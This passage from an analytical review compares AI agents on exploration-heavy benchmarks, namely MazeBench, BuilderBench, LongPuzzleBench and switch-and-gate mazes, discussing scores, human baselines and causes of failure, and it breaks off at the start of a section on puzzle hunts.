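Astra's 23 gems on the leaderboard come from a run in Codex that lasted 20,673 actions. Zeng and colleagues compared it with a run of the same model in Schema, where the agent writes the rules as a program. After the same number of actions, and with similar token use, the Schema run had 30 gems and had visited 133 rooms.

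Both runs had visited 95 rooms by action 10,000. Schema had 16 gems at that point, and Codex must have had at least about as many, because it gained only five over the next 10,000 actions and finished with 23. Over those same 10,000 actions, Schema gained 13 gems and 38 new rooms, while Codex gained 18 rooms. Codex also repeated earlier board states more often. The researchers' measure of how often the board was in a new state averaged 40% for Codex and 54% for Schema.

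This pattern fits the idea that a program holds up better than notes as the history gets longer. By about action 20,000, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, excluding comments, while a variant that kept its rules in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. But there is only one run of each kind, and in a world this open, one lucky turn can lead to a whole region of new rooms. The Codex run visited seven rooms that the Schema run did not.

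The Schema run continued to 27,819 actions over 36 hours and ended with 33 gems and 139 rooms. Astra found one gem 19 actions after the previous one, in the same room, while another took 4,765 actions. The first ten gems took 4,163 actions, and each of the next two sets of ten took about 8,000. The last three took another 7,300, so Astra was still finding gems when the run ended, but much more slowly.

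### How far people get

Zeng and colleagues list the 50 best human entries on MazeBench's public leaderboard as of 19 September 2026. The median is 29 of 100 gems and 137 rooms, both slightly below what Astra reached with Schema, which included 33 gems. Nine of the 50 players have fewer than ten gems, so a score below ten percent can still rank among the top 50 people.

Human scores are low mainly because the world is very large and players stop when they like. The player in 50th place found seven gems in 53 minutes. The average recorded time of 37 hours is misleading because a few very long entries, including one of 286 hours, raise it. Half of the players recorded about 15 hours or less.

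The closest comparison is with the player in 22nd place, who also has 33 gems:

| Player | Gems | Rooms | Actions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Schema | 33 | 139 | 27,819 | 36 |
| Person in 22nd place | 33 | 135 | 51,825 | 15 |
| Person in 4th place | 79 | 233 | 63,543 | 11 |

Astra took about half as many actions as the person with the same score, but more than twice as much time. The best models on ARC-AGI-3 also took fewer actions than people.

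The last row shows a player who found 79 gems in under 11 hours, more than twice Astra's total in less than a third of the time. Seven other people found between 77 and 80. Astra has passed the median of the top 50, which is a reasonable stand-in for a keen player who eventually loses interest, but it is still far behind the people who played to the end.

Nobody has collected all 100 gems. Nine players have visited exactly 233 rooms and none has visited more, which suggests that the other 23 are closed off or that nobody has found the way in. If so, the practical maximum may be closer to 80 gems than 100, and the leaderboard percentages understate how much of the reachable world each model has finished.

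### One rule, 25,000 actions apart

Ice is a good example of a rule the player has to learn and remember. One action moves the player one tile on ordinary ground, but on ice the player slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. The player can turn partway across only where a wall or block stops the slide. A route over ice therefore has to be planned as a series of stopping points, and the most direct-looking path to a gem may be impossible.

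Astra first encountered this in room IxG. At action 2,629 of the Schema run, it moved down, slid across two tiles and stopped in front of a wall. It added sliding to its program, then tested the new rule with nine more moves, including one that carried it off the ice onto the first ordinary tile. The program predicted all nine correctly. It could also reproduce all 2,638 actions of the run so far, so the new rule hadn't broken any older ones.

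Nearly 25,000 actions later, Astra entered room NxE, which contains an ice maze. By then its conversation had been compacted at least 35 times, but it still had the program. Astra looked at the room from several angles, made one move to find out what kind of tile it had been standing on, and entered the positions of the walls and ice. It changed none of the program's 58 main functions and classes, because the rule from IxG already covered everything that could happen.

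A standard search method then found a route of 38 actions. Astra followed it, every observation matched the prediction, and the last action collected the run's 33rd gem. Astra took 42 actions in total from walking in to picking up the gem.

The researchers picked this case because it went well, and it doesn't show that Astra needed a program to remember the rule. A careful note-taker could also have written down "You slide on ice until something stops you." The program's clearer advantage is that Astra could search it. Working out 38 slides in a row from that sentence is slow and error-prone, and an early mistake would spoil the rest of the route. The version of Schema without search had the same trouble on ARC-AGI-3.

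### BuilderBench: known rules, unknown method

MazeBench rewards an agent often enough to keep it exploring, whereas an agent in BuilderBench can try for a long time without any sign of progress. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, a handful of cubes and 51 structures to build. The agent receives the coordinates of each cube's centre in the target structure, and succeeds if all of those cubes are in place and stay there.

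The agent has to discover how to build the structure, but little else is hidden. From the prompt, it learns how the controls work, that the cubes are 4 cm along each edge, and that the simulator follows ordinary physics. It can tell the arm to pick up a cube and place it somewhere, to pick one up and keep holding it, or to move its hand to a given position. It can also make small adjustments directly, such as nudging a cube sideways.

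BuilderBench calls a task easy if a plain sequence of pick-and-place commands solves it, however long the sequence, and hard if the obvious sequence fails. By this standard, a tower of ten cubes is barely harder than a tower of two.

The T-block has only three cubes, one at the bottom and two side by side on top. Each top cube's centre is 2 cm to one side of the middle. The bottom cube is 4 cm wide, so it also ends 2 cm from the middle, and each top cube balances exactly on its edge. In practice, the first one slides off. The solution is to turn the bottom cube by 45 degrees, so that its corners point towards the two sides. From the middle to a corner is half the diagonal:

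$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 2.8 \text{ cm}$$

The support now extends 0.8 cm past the centre of each top cube, and both stay up.

Other hard tasks depend on different discoveries:

- **Packing.** Four cubes have to sit on the floor so close together that they would overlap if they faced the usual way. They fit if the agent turns each one by 45 degrees. The gripper's fingers then have no room to set down the last cube, so the agent has to nudge it in.
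- **Overhang.** The agent has five cubes but targets for only three, which stick out too far to stand by themselves. It has to use the other two as counterweights. At every level, the shared centre of mass of all the cubes above must lie over the cube that supports them.
- **Leaning tower.** Seven cubes lean out to one side. The agent has to prop up each overhanging cube with a temporary scaffold, add a counterweight, and take the scaffold away to use again higher up.

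### The scores of March 2026

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their highest reasoning settings, each with two kinds of agent. The simpler kind had one attempt at a task and could see its last 16 steps. The other, Reflexion, had three attempts, and wrote a summary of what had gone wrong to read before trying again.

The Reflexion agents solved more than 90% of the 23 easy tasks on average. Reflexion with Gemini 3 Flash did best on the 27 hard tasks, solving two (7%). The others apparently solved none. Each agent ran only once per task, so a single lucky success would have raised a hard-task score by almost four percentage points.

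Agents often got some of the cubes into place, but this partial progress can be misleading. In the T-block, placing two of the three cubes is easy because the arm can hold the second one where it belongs. But while the arm is holding that cube, it cannot fetch the third.

The researchers also trained seven reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, on tasks with up to four cubes. The algorithms started with no knowledge of language or physics, and all seven dropped to zero as the structures became more complex. It seems that plenty of practice isn't enough if the practice is mostly random.

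There is no human baseline. Most people would probably see that the T-block needs a trick, but nobody has published how many would find it, or how many could build the leaning tower with a robot arm and a page of coordinates. The 7% score comes from three models from early 2026, before the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores later that year, so it may not hold for the best models now.

### Is exploration the bottleneck?

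In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach examine four failures by Opus 4.6 with Reflexion and conclude that the main problem is exploration. They say the agent nearly always takes the action it expects to solve the task immediately, and hardly ever tries something just to see what happens.

The T-block task supports these claims well. In its first attempt, Opus put a cube on the edge of the bottom one three times, and it fell each time. Opus then wrote that the two top cubes might hold each other up if it could get both into place. By the end of the third attempt, it had concluded that two out of three was the best possible result. Its closing notes listed "wedging, angling" as ideas for another time but called them unlikely to work. Angling was the solution, and Opus could easily have tested it by turning the bottom cube once.

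In the packing task, Opus attributed its misplaced cubes to a supposed error of about 2 cm in one of the gripper's two orientations. It never tested this, although picking up one cube in an open space would have shown whether the error was real.

In a third case, Opus did form a hypothesis and plan a test, which Ghugare and colleagues say the agents fail to do. The target was two cubes in mid-air, one above the other, which the agent can achieve by stacking the cubes and lifting them together. Opus guessed that there was an invisible base under the target and planned to place a cube there to see if it stayed up. Ghugare and colleagues object that the first attempt had already refuted this guess, since the cubes had come to rest on the ground. Opus seems to have failed here because it overlooked that evidence and had no better idea, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

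The researchers would count this as exploration too, because they use the word both for trying actions in the world and for searching "in the space of thoughts" for a new plan. The second meaning is so broad that it covers almost any failure to think of the solution. The T-block can be solved on paper, without an experiment, by comparing half an edge with half a diagonal. The prompt contains every number needed.

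The set-up may also have discouraged experiments. BuilderBench allows unlimited practice in principle, but these agents had at most three attempts, each with a time limit. In one T-block attempt, Opus worked out that it had 12.3 seconds left, enough for three more operations. With so little time, any experiment makes an agent less likely to finish. MazeBench is a fairer test of whether a model will explore when it has the time, because a run can last tens of thousands of actions and a reset uses only one.

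Ghugare and colleagues list two other causes. Agents sometimes put a cube where another one already stood, which is a planning error, and they rarely used the fine controls that nudging requires. An agent could have the right idea for the packing task and still fail on the last cube. DiG-bench and Witness separated such causes by giving the model the missing rule and letting it play again. The equivalent here would be to tell Opus to turn the bottom cube and see whether it could finish the T. The diagnosis of BuilderBench relies instead on the agents' notes and videos of their attempts. This evidence makes poor exploration a plausible main cause but doesn't show what share of the failures it explains.

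## LongPuzzleBench: boards that an early move can make unsolvable

In BuilderBench, an agent that dropped a cube could usually pick it up again. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead tested 14 agents on puzzles in which early moves limit later ones and can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike the BuilderBench researchers, they also repeatedly restored the same failed boards and changed one thing the agent knew.

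### Six games, one hour

| Game | What the player has to do | Levels | Objectives | Dead ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt Unscrew | Move screws between holes until every board has come off | 16 | 2 | Yes |
| Nut and Bolt | Sort coloured nuts so that each stack has one colour | 13 | 5 | Yes |
| Rush Hour | Slide vehicles aside to let one out | 30 | 3 | No |
| Truck Escape | Send vehicles away in an order that works | 5 | 1 | No |
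| Maze Paint | Slide a ball until it has painted every cell | 30 | 3 | No |
| Color Connect | Join matching colours with paths that don't cross | 20 | 2 | No |

An objective is one game at one difficulty, such as the ten Hard levels of Rush Hour. The agent starts at a menu, is told to complete all the levels in the objective, and has 60 minutes. It sees screenshots and acts with clicks, drags and key presses. The prompt contains no rules, but the games' on-screen instructions stay visible. The agent must solve each level to reach the next, and it gets credit for an objective only if it solves every level.

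In the two games with dead ends, the screen doesn't show that a board is lost. Further moves just stop working. The agent can restart a level at any time, but it has to decide to do so, and failed attempts use up the same hour. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out automatic resets because the agent could infer from a reset that it had failed.

### How the free holes run out

A screw in Bolt Unscrew can move only to a free hole. If the move releases a board, holes may open up again. Otherwise, the player has one fewer free hole.

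In a hypothetical level, three screws hold board A, three more hold board B, and three holes are free. Removing a board's last screw makes the board fall and uncovers the three holes behind it. Screws can't go back into a hanging board.

| Move | Safe order | Free holes left | Losing order | Free holes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a screw from A | 2 | Take a screw from A | 2 |
| 2 | Take a screw from A | 1 | Take a screw from B | 1 |
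| 3 | Take A's last screw; A falls | 3 | Take a screw from A | 0 |
| 4 | Take a screw from B | 2 | No move works | 0 |

After two moves, both players have removed two screws and have one free hole. But the second player has already lost, because each board still needs two holes. That player can make one more legal move and discovers the loss only when the fourth move is rejected.

The real levels are larger, and the first Hard level has 24 boards. After three moves on that level, a known solution and the agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had each removed four boards and had two free holes left. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled both holes and got stuck with 20 boards still attached. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

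### The results of September 2026

The researchers ran each agent once per objective between 16 and 26 September. Ten of the agents were general-purpose models, which played both with and without the ability to run code.

| Model | Score without code | Objectives solved, of 16 | Bolt Unscrew Hard levels solved, of 8 | Score with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 15 | 3 | 91.7% |
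| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 13 | 2 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 11 | 2 | 88.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7% | 8 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 8 | 0 | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 8 | 0 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 7 | 1 | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0% | 6 | 0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.9% | 4 | 0 | 36.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9% | 4 | 0 | 39.4% |

The middle two columns also cover play without code. In that setting, only the top three of the ten models solved any objectives harder than Medium, for a combined total of 12.

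The other four agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and three Qwen3-VL models, specialise in operating screens. They completed no objectives and solved eight levels in 64 runs. They are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and played in a different harness that showed them only the last two screenshots, so their results don't show that specialising is a handicap.

No agent completed Bolt Unscrew Hard, with or without code, but this hardly shows in the headline score. The score averages the objectives within each game and then averages the six games. Bolt Unscrew has two objectives, and Astra solved the easy one, so it got 50% for that game and 100% for the other five:

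$$\frac{5 \times 100\% + 50\%}{6} \approx 91.7\%$$

Failing the hardest objective therefore lowers a model's score by 8.3 points. Truck Escape has only one objective, worth 16.7 points, and all ten general-purpose models solved it. Those points make up about half of GPT-6 Luna's 33.9% score.

The zero on Bolt Unscrew Hard also understates Astra's progress. Without code, Astra solved three of the eight levels and reached the fourth with two minutes left. With code, it solved four. The one-hour limit may be a serious constraint. The person who set the human reference made 2,500 clicks on this objective, while an agent at the models' typical pace could make only about 1,000 inputs in an hour.

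Some of the weaker models gave up before time ran out. In runs without code, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna quit between 56% and 69% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna typically quit after seven minutes. Terra had completed more levels than Qwen3.8 Flash after 15 minutes, but Qwen kept playing and overtook it.

The ranking has other weaknesses. The OpenAI models ran at medium reasoning effort and the rest at high or maximum effort, and the researchers tested no Claude or Gemini models. With one run per objective, luck can also matter a lot. GPT-6 Sol solved all ten levels of Color Connect Hard without code, but when it could use code, it gave up on the same objective without solving any.

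### What code adds

In the code setting, an agent can write programs that analyse its screenshots or search for moves. It still has to play by clicking and dragging, and it is not allowed to read the game's source code or hidden state.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher with code. On Maze Paint Hard without code, it made 47 to 84 tool calls per level and ran out of time on the tenth level. With code, it copied most boards into a program, searched for a solution and replayed the moves. This took three or four calls per level, and it finished all ten levels in 18 minutes.

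Writing a program to solve the board is a useful skill, but it differs from looking at the board and judging which move is safe. The model has to read the board correctly and write a suitable search, and the program then looks ahead. Sol spent only 8.5% of its steps on plain looking and clicking, compared with 65.7% for Astra, so equal scores when code is allowed could reflect very different kinds of play. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the scores without code as their measure of visual solving.

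With code, six models scored higher, three scored lower and Astra's score didn't change. Much of the gain came from speed. When a model solved a level in both settings and used code to compute something, it typically took 60% as long as it did without code. The researchers describe searches run in code for Maze Paint, Nut and Bolt, and Color Connect, but not for Bolt Unscrew, perhaps because hanging boards are harder to copy into a program than a grid.

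### Stating the rules

The researchers then investigated why agents lose. They ran the main experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated some with Terra and Luna, but did not use Astra in any of them.

In one set of runs, Sol began with a card that explained the game's rules but gave no strategy. At intervals, Sol was asked to state the rules. By the end, it got 88% of them right with the card and 43% without it. The difference in levels completed was much smaller, at 60% with the card and 50% without it. In 16 sessions, Sol could state every rule at the last check, but in seven of those it still left levels unsolved.

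Hidden rules evidently account for much less of the difficulty on LongPuzzleBench than on DiG-bench, where a similar description let Gemini 3.1 Pro win nearly every game. An agent can know that a screw needs an empty hole and still not see that its next move will waste the last one.

### Announcing that the board is lost

For the next experiment, Zhang and colleagues restored 24 Bolt Unscrew boards on which no move was possible and let Sol continue from each.

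| What Sol was told | Boards from which it recovered, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8 |
| The board can't be completed and recovery is required | 23 |
| The same, plus the name of the restart button | 22 |

In 16 of the 24 runs without the message, when a screw didn't move, Sol treated this as a missed click and tried another hole. That is a sensible guess in most software, where a click with no effect often did miss. Sol never restarted any of the 12 solvable boards used as a control, so the message didn't work by making it restart at random.

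The researchers conclude that the agent knew how to restart but hadn't inferred that it should. This is a little less certain because the message told Sol to recover as well as that the board was lost. Telling Sol only that the board was lost would have been a cleaner test.

The message's effect also varied by model and game. In a smaller follow-up, Luna recovered from none of six lost boards without the message and five with it, while Terra recovered from five without it and six with it. On Nut and Bolt, none of the three models recovered in any of 27 trials, even when the message named the restart button.

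In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) found something similar in ordinary desktop software. They pushed agents off a working sequence of actions and checked whether the agents returned to the earlier state. The agents rarely did so on their own. When the researchers asked them to go back and showed them the state to restore, the agents' success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The strongest models in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than the ones here. An agent in a document editor can also often repair a mistake without going back, so failing to restore the old state is less clearly an error there than in a puzzle dead end.

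### Remembering the failure

After a restart, the agent has a solvable board but still needs a better plan. Across the two games and three models, none of the 153 runs that began at a dead end completed the level. This result is less bad than it sounds, because each run had only five minutes, including the time Sol spent recognising the dead end. In the main experiment, no run lasted more than 24 actions, while the known solution to the first level takes 16 moves, each of which may need two clicks.

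Sol's behavior in the time it had is better evidence. In the two conditions with a message, it recovered 45 times, and after 34 of those recoveries it created a new dead end, typically about two minutes later.

To see whether memory would help, the researchers took 24 of Sol's failures and had it retry each level from the start under three conditions, with its record of the failed attempt erased, kept, or replaced with its own summary of what had gone wrong. None of the 72 retries completed the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. In a follow-up with all three models, none of the 54 retries completed the level either.

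Sol's summaries help to explain why. In all 24, Sol attributed the failure to bad clicks or missing screenshots and did not mention that the free holes had run out. In 15, it recommended continuing with the plan that had just failed. Sol missed the lack of free holes partly because many of its records stopped before the final stuck board, although several already showed the holes filling up.

These retries had the same five-minute limit, so they don't rule out that memory can help an agent finish. They suggest that a wrong explanation of a failure does little to help an agent avoid it. The researchers didn't test a correct explanation, such as a note saying that the last free hole should be used only for a screw whose removal releases a board. That test would have shown whether Sol had trouble finding the lesson or applying it.

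### Do agents ignore their future options?

According to Zhang and colleagues, all of these failures occur because agents judge a move by the visible progress it makes and overlook the options it leaves. Maze Paint offers some support. Near the end of a level, the ball often has to cross painted cells to reach the last unpainted ones, so good moves may show no progress. In failed attempts, 30% of the moves over the last fifth of the board returned to an earlier position, compared with 6% in successful attempts. However, the failed attempts may have been on harder levels.

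The Bolt Unscrew evidence is more ambiguous. When one free hole was left, 55 of 73 moves filled it and ended the level. But in 28 of those 55 cases, the agent had said the move would release a board. If it had been right, the move could have reopened holes, so a player who cared only about keeping options open might have chosen it too. The agent predicted the wrong result in these cases, and it may have misread which screws held the board or failed to work out what would happen when one was removed.

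The explanation also doesn't account for all of Astra's results. Astra solved all five Nut and Bolt objectives in both settings, although a careless transfer in that game can also make a board unsolvable without warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Nut and Bolt mostly rewards keeping track of visible stacks. They may be right, but Astra must still have avoided the dead ends or escaped from them.

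A separate test suggests that irreversible mistakes are a wider problem. It used Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, report that GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved between 81% and 87% of 225 levels when they saw the board again after every few moves. Of the models' 140 failures, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. Both models did about as well from pictures as from text, so misreading the picture was probably not the main cause. The test stopped at the first such push, so it can't show whether the models would have noticed the mistake and started again.

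### One human player

The human reference for LongPuzzleBench is a single person, who solved all 16 objectives within the time limit. This proves the objectives are possible, but it is weak evidence of how most people would do.

The human player also did not reliably spot dead ends. They reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts (75%) at Bolt Unscrew levels, compared with 173 of 439 (39%) for the agents. The agents attempted a different mix of levels, so their lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were more careful. On Nut and Bolt, the player typically made five transfers on an unsolvable board before undoing a move or restarting.

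The player's advantage on Bolt Unscrew seems to have come from changing approach sooner after a failed attempt. On the fourth Hard level, both the player and Astra began by filling all four free holes without removing a board. The player then changed the opening, removed 12 of the 14 boards on the second attempt and finished on the third. Astra, playing with code, hit the same kind of dead end in each of its first five attempts and finished on the eighth. Without code, Astra had time for only one failed attempt, so this contrast rests on one person and one run.

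Astra solved the hardest Nut and Bolt level without code, making 65 changes to the stacks and never restarting. The player needed 431 changes and 17 restarts.

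## Mazes with switches and gates: locating the cause of failure

The LongPuzzleBench researchers looked for causes of failure by changing what the agent knew. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026, revised 1 December) instead introduces mazes designed to be changed one part at a time. The mazes are a preview of the MultiNet v2.0 benchmark and test vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

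The researchers wanted to distinguish four reasons an agent might fail. It might misread the maze, never learn what an object does, use the objects in the wrong order, or fail to recover from a mistake.

### How the mazes are built

The agent starts on a grid of between 8×8 and 14×14 cells and has to reach a goal. It can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle, or choose "done". It knows the goal and the names of the actions, but not what any object is for. A maze can contain:

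- **Keys and doors.** The agent picks up a key while standing on it, then toggles the door from a neighbouring cell. A key has the same colour as its door.
- **Switches and gates.** The agent toggles a switch while standing on it, and a gate elsewhere opens at once. The switch looks like a circle on a tile, and nothing in the picture connects it to the gate.
- **Distractors.** These are decoys that the agent doesn't need.
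- **Chains.** These force the agent to do things in order, for example by putting a switch behind a locked door.

The researchers can add or remove any of these while keeping the graphics, actions and scoring the same. Two hand-made ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a model wins one and loses the other.

The researchers designed some mazes by hand and generated others with a language model, for a pool of 214. A program then searched for each maze's shortest solution. Further checks flagged mechanisms the agent could bypass and confirmed that it couldn't reach the later parts of a chain early. They also confirmed that no single decoy could make a maze unsolvable, so a detour to a decoy doesn't create the kind of dead end found in LongPuzzleBench.

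For the main test, the researchers chose 50 mazes whose shortest solutions range from about 20 actions to more than 80. Thirty-five of them contain a switch and gate.

### What the agent sees, and when a run ends

On each turn, the agent gets an overhead picture of the whole maze and pictures of its three previous steps, labelled with its inventory and the actions it chose. It also gets its starting position and a text list of every mechanism event so far. No text describes the current state or what the last action did, so the agent has to compare the pictures.

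A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or has used three times as many actions as the shortest solution. It also ends if the agent stalls, meaning 30 steps in a row with no change in its position, its inventory or any mechanism.

### The results

The main test covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its "xhigh" thinking setting, along with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B, both with thinking switched on. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens per turn and played each maze once. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

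| Model | Solved, of 50 | With a switch and gate, of 35 | Without, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (22%) | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 (14%) | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 (8%) | 0 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 (2%) | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 (2%) | 0 | 1 |

The three original models together solved 5 of the 50 mazes, succeeding in 6 of 150 runs (4%). The two newer models scored above ten percent overall, but they also scored zero on the mazes with switches.

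The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of mazes, because a model that never gets past a gate can score at most 30%. Astra solved 73% of the 15 mazes that can be solved without a switch. Between them, the five models solved 12 of those 15, so 35 of the 38 unsolved mazes contain switches.

### Measuring progress

With so few solutions, the researchers also scored how far each run got. Their program can find the shortest solution from any state, not just from the start. If $d(s_0)$ is the number of actions needed at the start and $d(s_T)$ the number still needed at the end, progress is

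$$p = 1 - \frac{d(s_T)}{d(s_0)}$$

A hypothetical corridor of seven cells shows the reason for counting actions instead of distance. The agent starts in cell 1, facing the goal in cell 7, with a switch in cell 3 and a gate in cell 5. The goal is six steps away, but the shortest solution takes seven actions: two steps, a toggle and four more steps.

Suppose the agent walks over the switch and stops at the gate. It has covered half the distance, but it now needs ten actions, because it has to turn round, go back, toggle the switch, turn round again and walk to the goal. Its progress is 1 − 10/7, or −43%. If it had stopped on the switch and toggled it, its progress would be 1 − 4/7, or +43%.

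The three original models averaged 29% progress on mazes with solutions of 30 actions or fewer, and 7% on those that needed more than 60. Over all 150 runs, the median run came no closer than 47.5 actions from the goal. The median maze takes between 46 and 59 actions to solve from the start, so many of the runs must have made little progress. Apart from the six successes, no run ended within three actions of the goal.

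### How the researchers inferred the causes

The researchers infer the causes of failure from patterns across the runs. They don't assign a cause to each failed run, so they can't tell what share of failures came from a given mistake, such as using objects in the wrong order.

To find out what makes a maze hard, they first fitted a regression for each maze property, predicting progress from that property and the model playing. Over all the runs, the regression using solution length explained the most variation, at 17%, compared with 12% for the number of gates, 10% for switches and 3% for distractors. On the 69 runs with solutions of 45 actions or fewer, the regression using gates explained 26%, compared with 25% for switches and only 1% for length. The models seem to do badly on long mazes whatever the mazes contain, while gates matter more in short ones. Even so, about three-quarters of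 the variation in the short mazes remains unexplained.

The researchers then compared switches with doors. The three models opened 15 doors but flipped only two switches. In 38 of the 105 runs with a switch, the agent stood on a switch that would have opened a gate. Kimi even solved a maze that required two keys and two doors in sequence. The researchers conclude that the models could see, navigate and carry out a plan well enough, but did not discover what a switch does.

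Failed runs ended differently across models. Opus 4.8 spent 91% of its last 30 actions driving into a wall. Kimi increasingly returned to cells it had already visited, and Qwen turned on the spot more and explored less. These descriptions are useful, but they don't show what first went wrong. An agent may drive into a wall because it misread the picture or because it has no other plan to try.

Other researchers have tied failures to causes more directly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for searching each of a navigation agent's failed runs for the earliest error responsible. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang and colleagues concluded that one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, struggled mainly to read the board. They tested this diagnosis by training only the model's vision module on board reading. The share of plain mazes it solved in a single answer rose from 14% to 67%, although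 the training had included no mazes. The same training didn't help a model that had trouble applying the rules. The MultiNet researchers report no comparable test of their diagnosis.

### Is discovery the problem?

No model solved a switch maze, so something about these mazes is clearly hard. The evidence that the missing step is discovery is weaker.

In 67 of the 105 runs, the agent never stood on a working switch. It may have failed to discover that the circle mattered, but it may also have got stuck on the way or never opened a door in front of the switch. In the runs where the agent did flip a switch, it still didn't reach the goal.

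Switches differ from doors in how they work as well as in familiarity. An agent toggles a door from the next cell but has to stand on a switch to operate it. An agent that had learned to toggle whatever was in front of it would get no response from a switch and might reasonably conclude that the switch did nothing. The project's own notes, *Multinet-v2.0 Interfaces*, describe toggling as acting on a "door, switch, or object in front". The notes list an extra action and seem to describe an older version of the software, but they show how natural it is to expect a switch to work like a door. Counting failed toggles made while facing a switch would help show whether agents make this mistake.

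The models experimented very little. The paper reports 132 toggles, once as the total for the 105 runs with switches and once as the total for all 150 runs. If the total for all 150 runs is right, the models averaged fewer than one toggle per run. The other total must then be a mistake, because four of the six successes came on mazes with doors and no switches, and opening a door takes a toggle. Seven in eight attempts to toggle or pick something up had no effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the models overused these actions, but for agents that have to find out what objects do, it looks more like they used them too little.

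Agents ignore useful things in other settings too. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) placed complete solutions inside coding and app tasks. On one set of coding tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. Their results improved somewhat when they were prompted to explore first. The models were older, and some may have treated a file labelled as the solution as off limits. That explanation does not apply to a switch in a maze.

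DiG-bench and Witness offer a better test of discovery, which is to tell the model the rules. The MultiNet researchers did something similar before the main test, when they tried 12 versions of the set-up on 15 other mazes. Three models played each maze, for 45 runs per version:

| Version | Runs solved, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Standard: picture plus a text description of the current state | 27 |
| Standard, with extended thinking | 30 |
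| Standard, with an explanation of each mechanism | 25 |
| Standard, without the earlier pictures | 14 |
| Standard, with compass directions instead of turns | 12 |
| Standard, without the text description | 5 |

Explaining the mechanisms didn't help at all, unlike on DiG-bench. This is evidence that working out the mechanisms isn't the main obstacle, but it isn't decisive. The text description may already have made the mechanisms easier to work out, and the result would mean little if few of the 15 mazes had switches. A decisive test would give models the explanation and the pictures, without the text description, on the 35 switch mazes. The trial didn't test this combination because each version changed only one thing.

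### Do the interface and the stopping rule lower the scores?

The interface clearly causes some of the failures. Removing the text description cut the number of solved runs from 27 to 5. The researchers then chose the picture-only version for the main test because they wanted to know whether a model can infer what an action did by comparing pictures. They warn that the scores describe performance with pictures alone and that the benchmark doesn't rank the models.

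Picture input doesn't necessarily prevent a frontier model from solving a maze. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved at least 99% of plain mazes from pictures when they saw the board again after every few moves. But those mazes had no hidden mechanisms, and neither model played the MultiNet mazes, so the result doesn't establish how much of the MultiNet mazes' difficulty is visual.

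The agent's short memory may matter as well. Each turn is a separate request that includes only three earlier pictures. An agent that keeps driving into a wall soon sees four identical pictures and three identical actions. This is evidence of a wall, but a model that misses it once is likely to miss it again, because the next turn looks almost the same. Opus 4.8 also reasoned less after a move that changed nothing, typically writing 234 tokens, compared with 579 after a move that made progress. The researchers didn't test a longer picture history. A version with three turns of accumulated chat history solved 15 runs, fewer than the standard version, so more history might not help.

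The stopping rule probably lowers scores much less. It ended 139 of the 150 runs, but 30 steps leave plenty of room to experiment on the spot, since an agent needs only eight actions to toggle once in each direction and return to its original heading. Some agents might still have recovered with more time, especially on long mazes, where the overall limit can exceed 240 actions, but the researchers report no runs without the rule.

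The rule may also be stricter in practice than described. Astra's last 30 steps covered seven cells, which should not count as a stall. If the rule ended those runs, the software must have required more than a change of position.

The researchers tested no people, so nobody knows how many would solve these mazes or how quickly they would try the switch. The nearest evidence comes from *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), in which people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3 games corrected 11 of 15 mistaken beliefs about how the games worked.

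## EnigmaEval: puzzle hunts with no stated method

The agent in the MultiNet mazes at least knew it had to reach a goal, but someone starting a puzzle-hunt puzzle may have only a title and a page of pictures, clues or numbers, with no question.

A puzzle hunt is a contest in which teams solve a series of such puzzles. The answer to each is usually a single word or short phrase, and finding the method is part of the puzzle. Several answers may be used in a metapuzzle, which teams solve by finding what those answers have in common. For example, BLACK, HAMMER, FROST, KNIFE and UNION lead to JACK, which forms a new word or phrase with each of them.

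The MIT Mystery Hunt, one of the largest puzzle hunts, drew over 5,000 people in about 280 teams in January 2026, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. The winning team took about 50 hours to complete some 230 puzzles.

### From a shopping list to an answer

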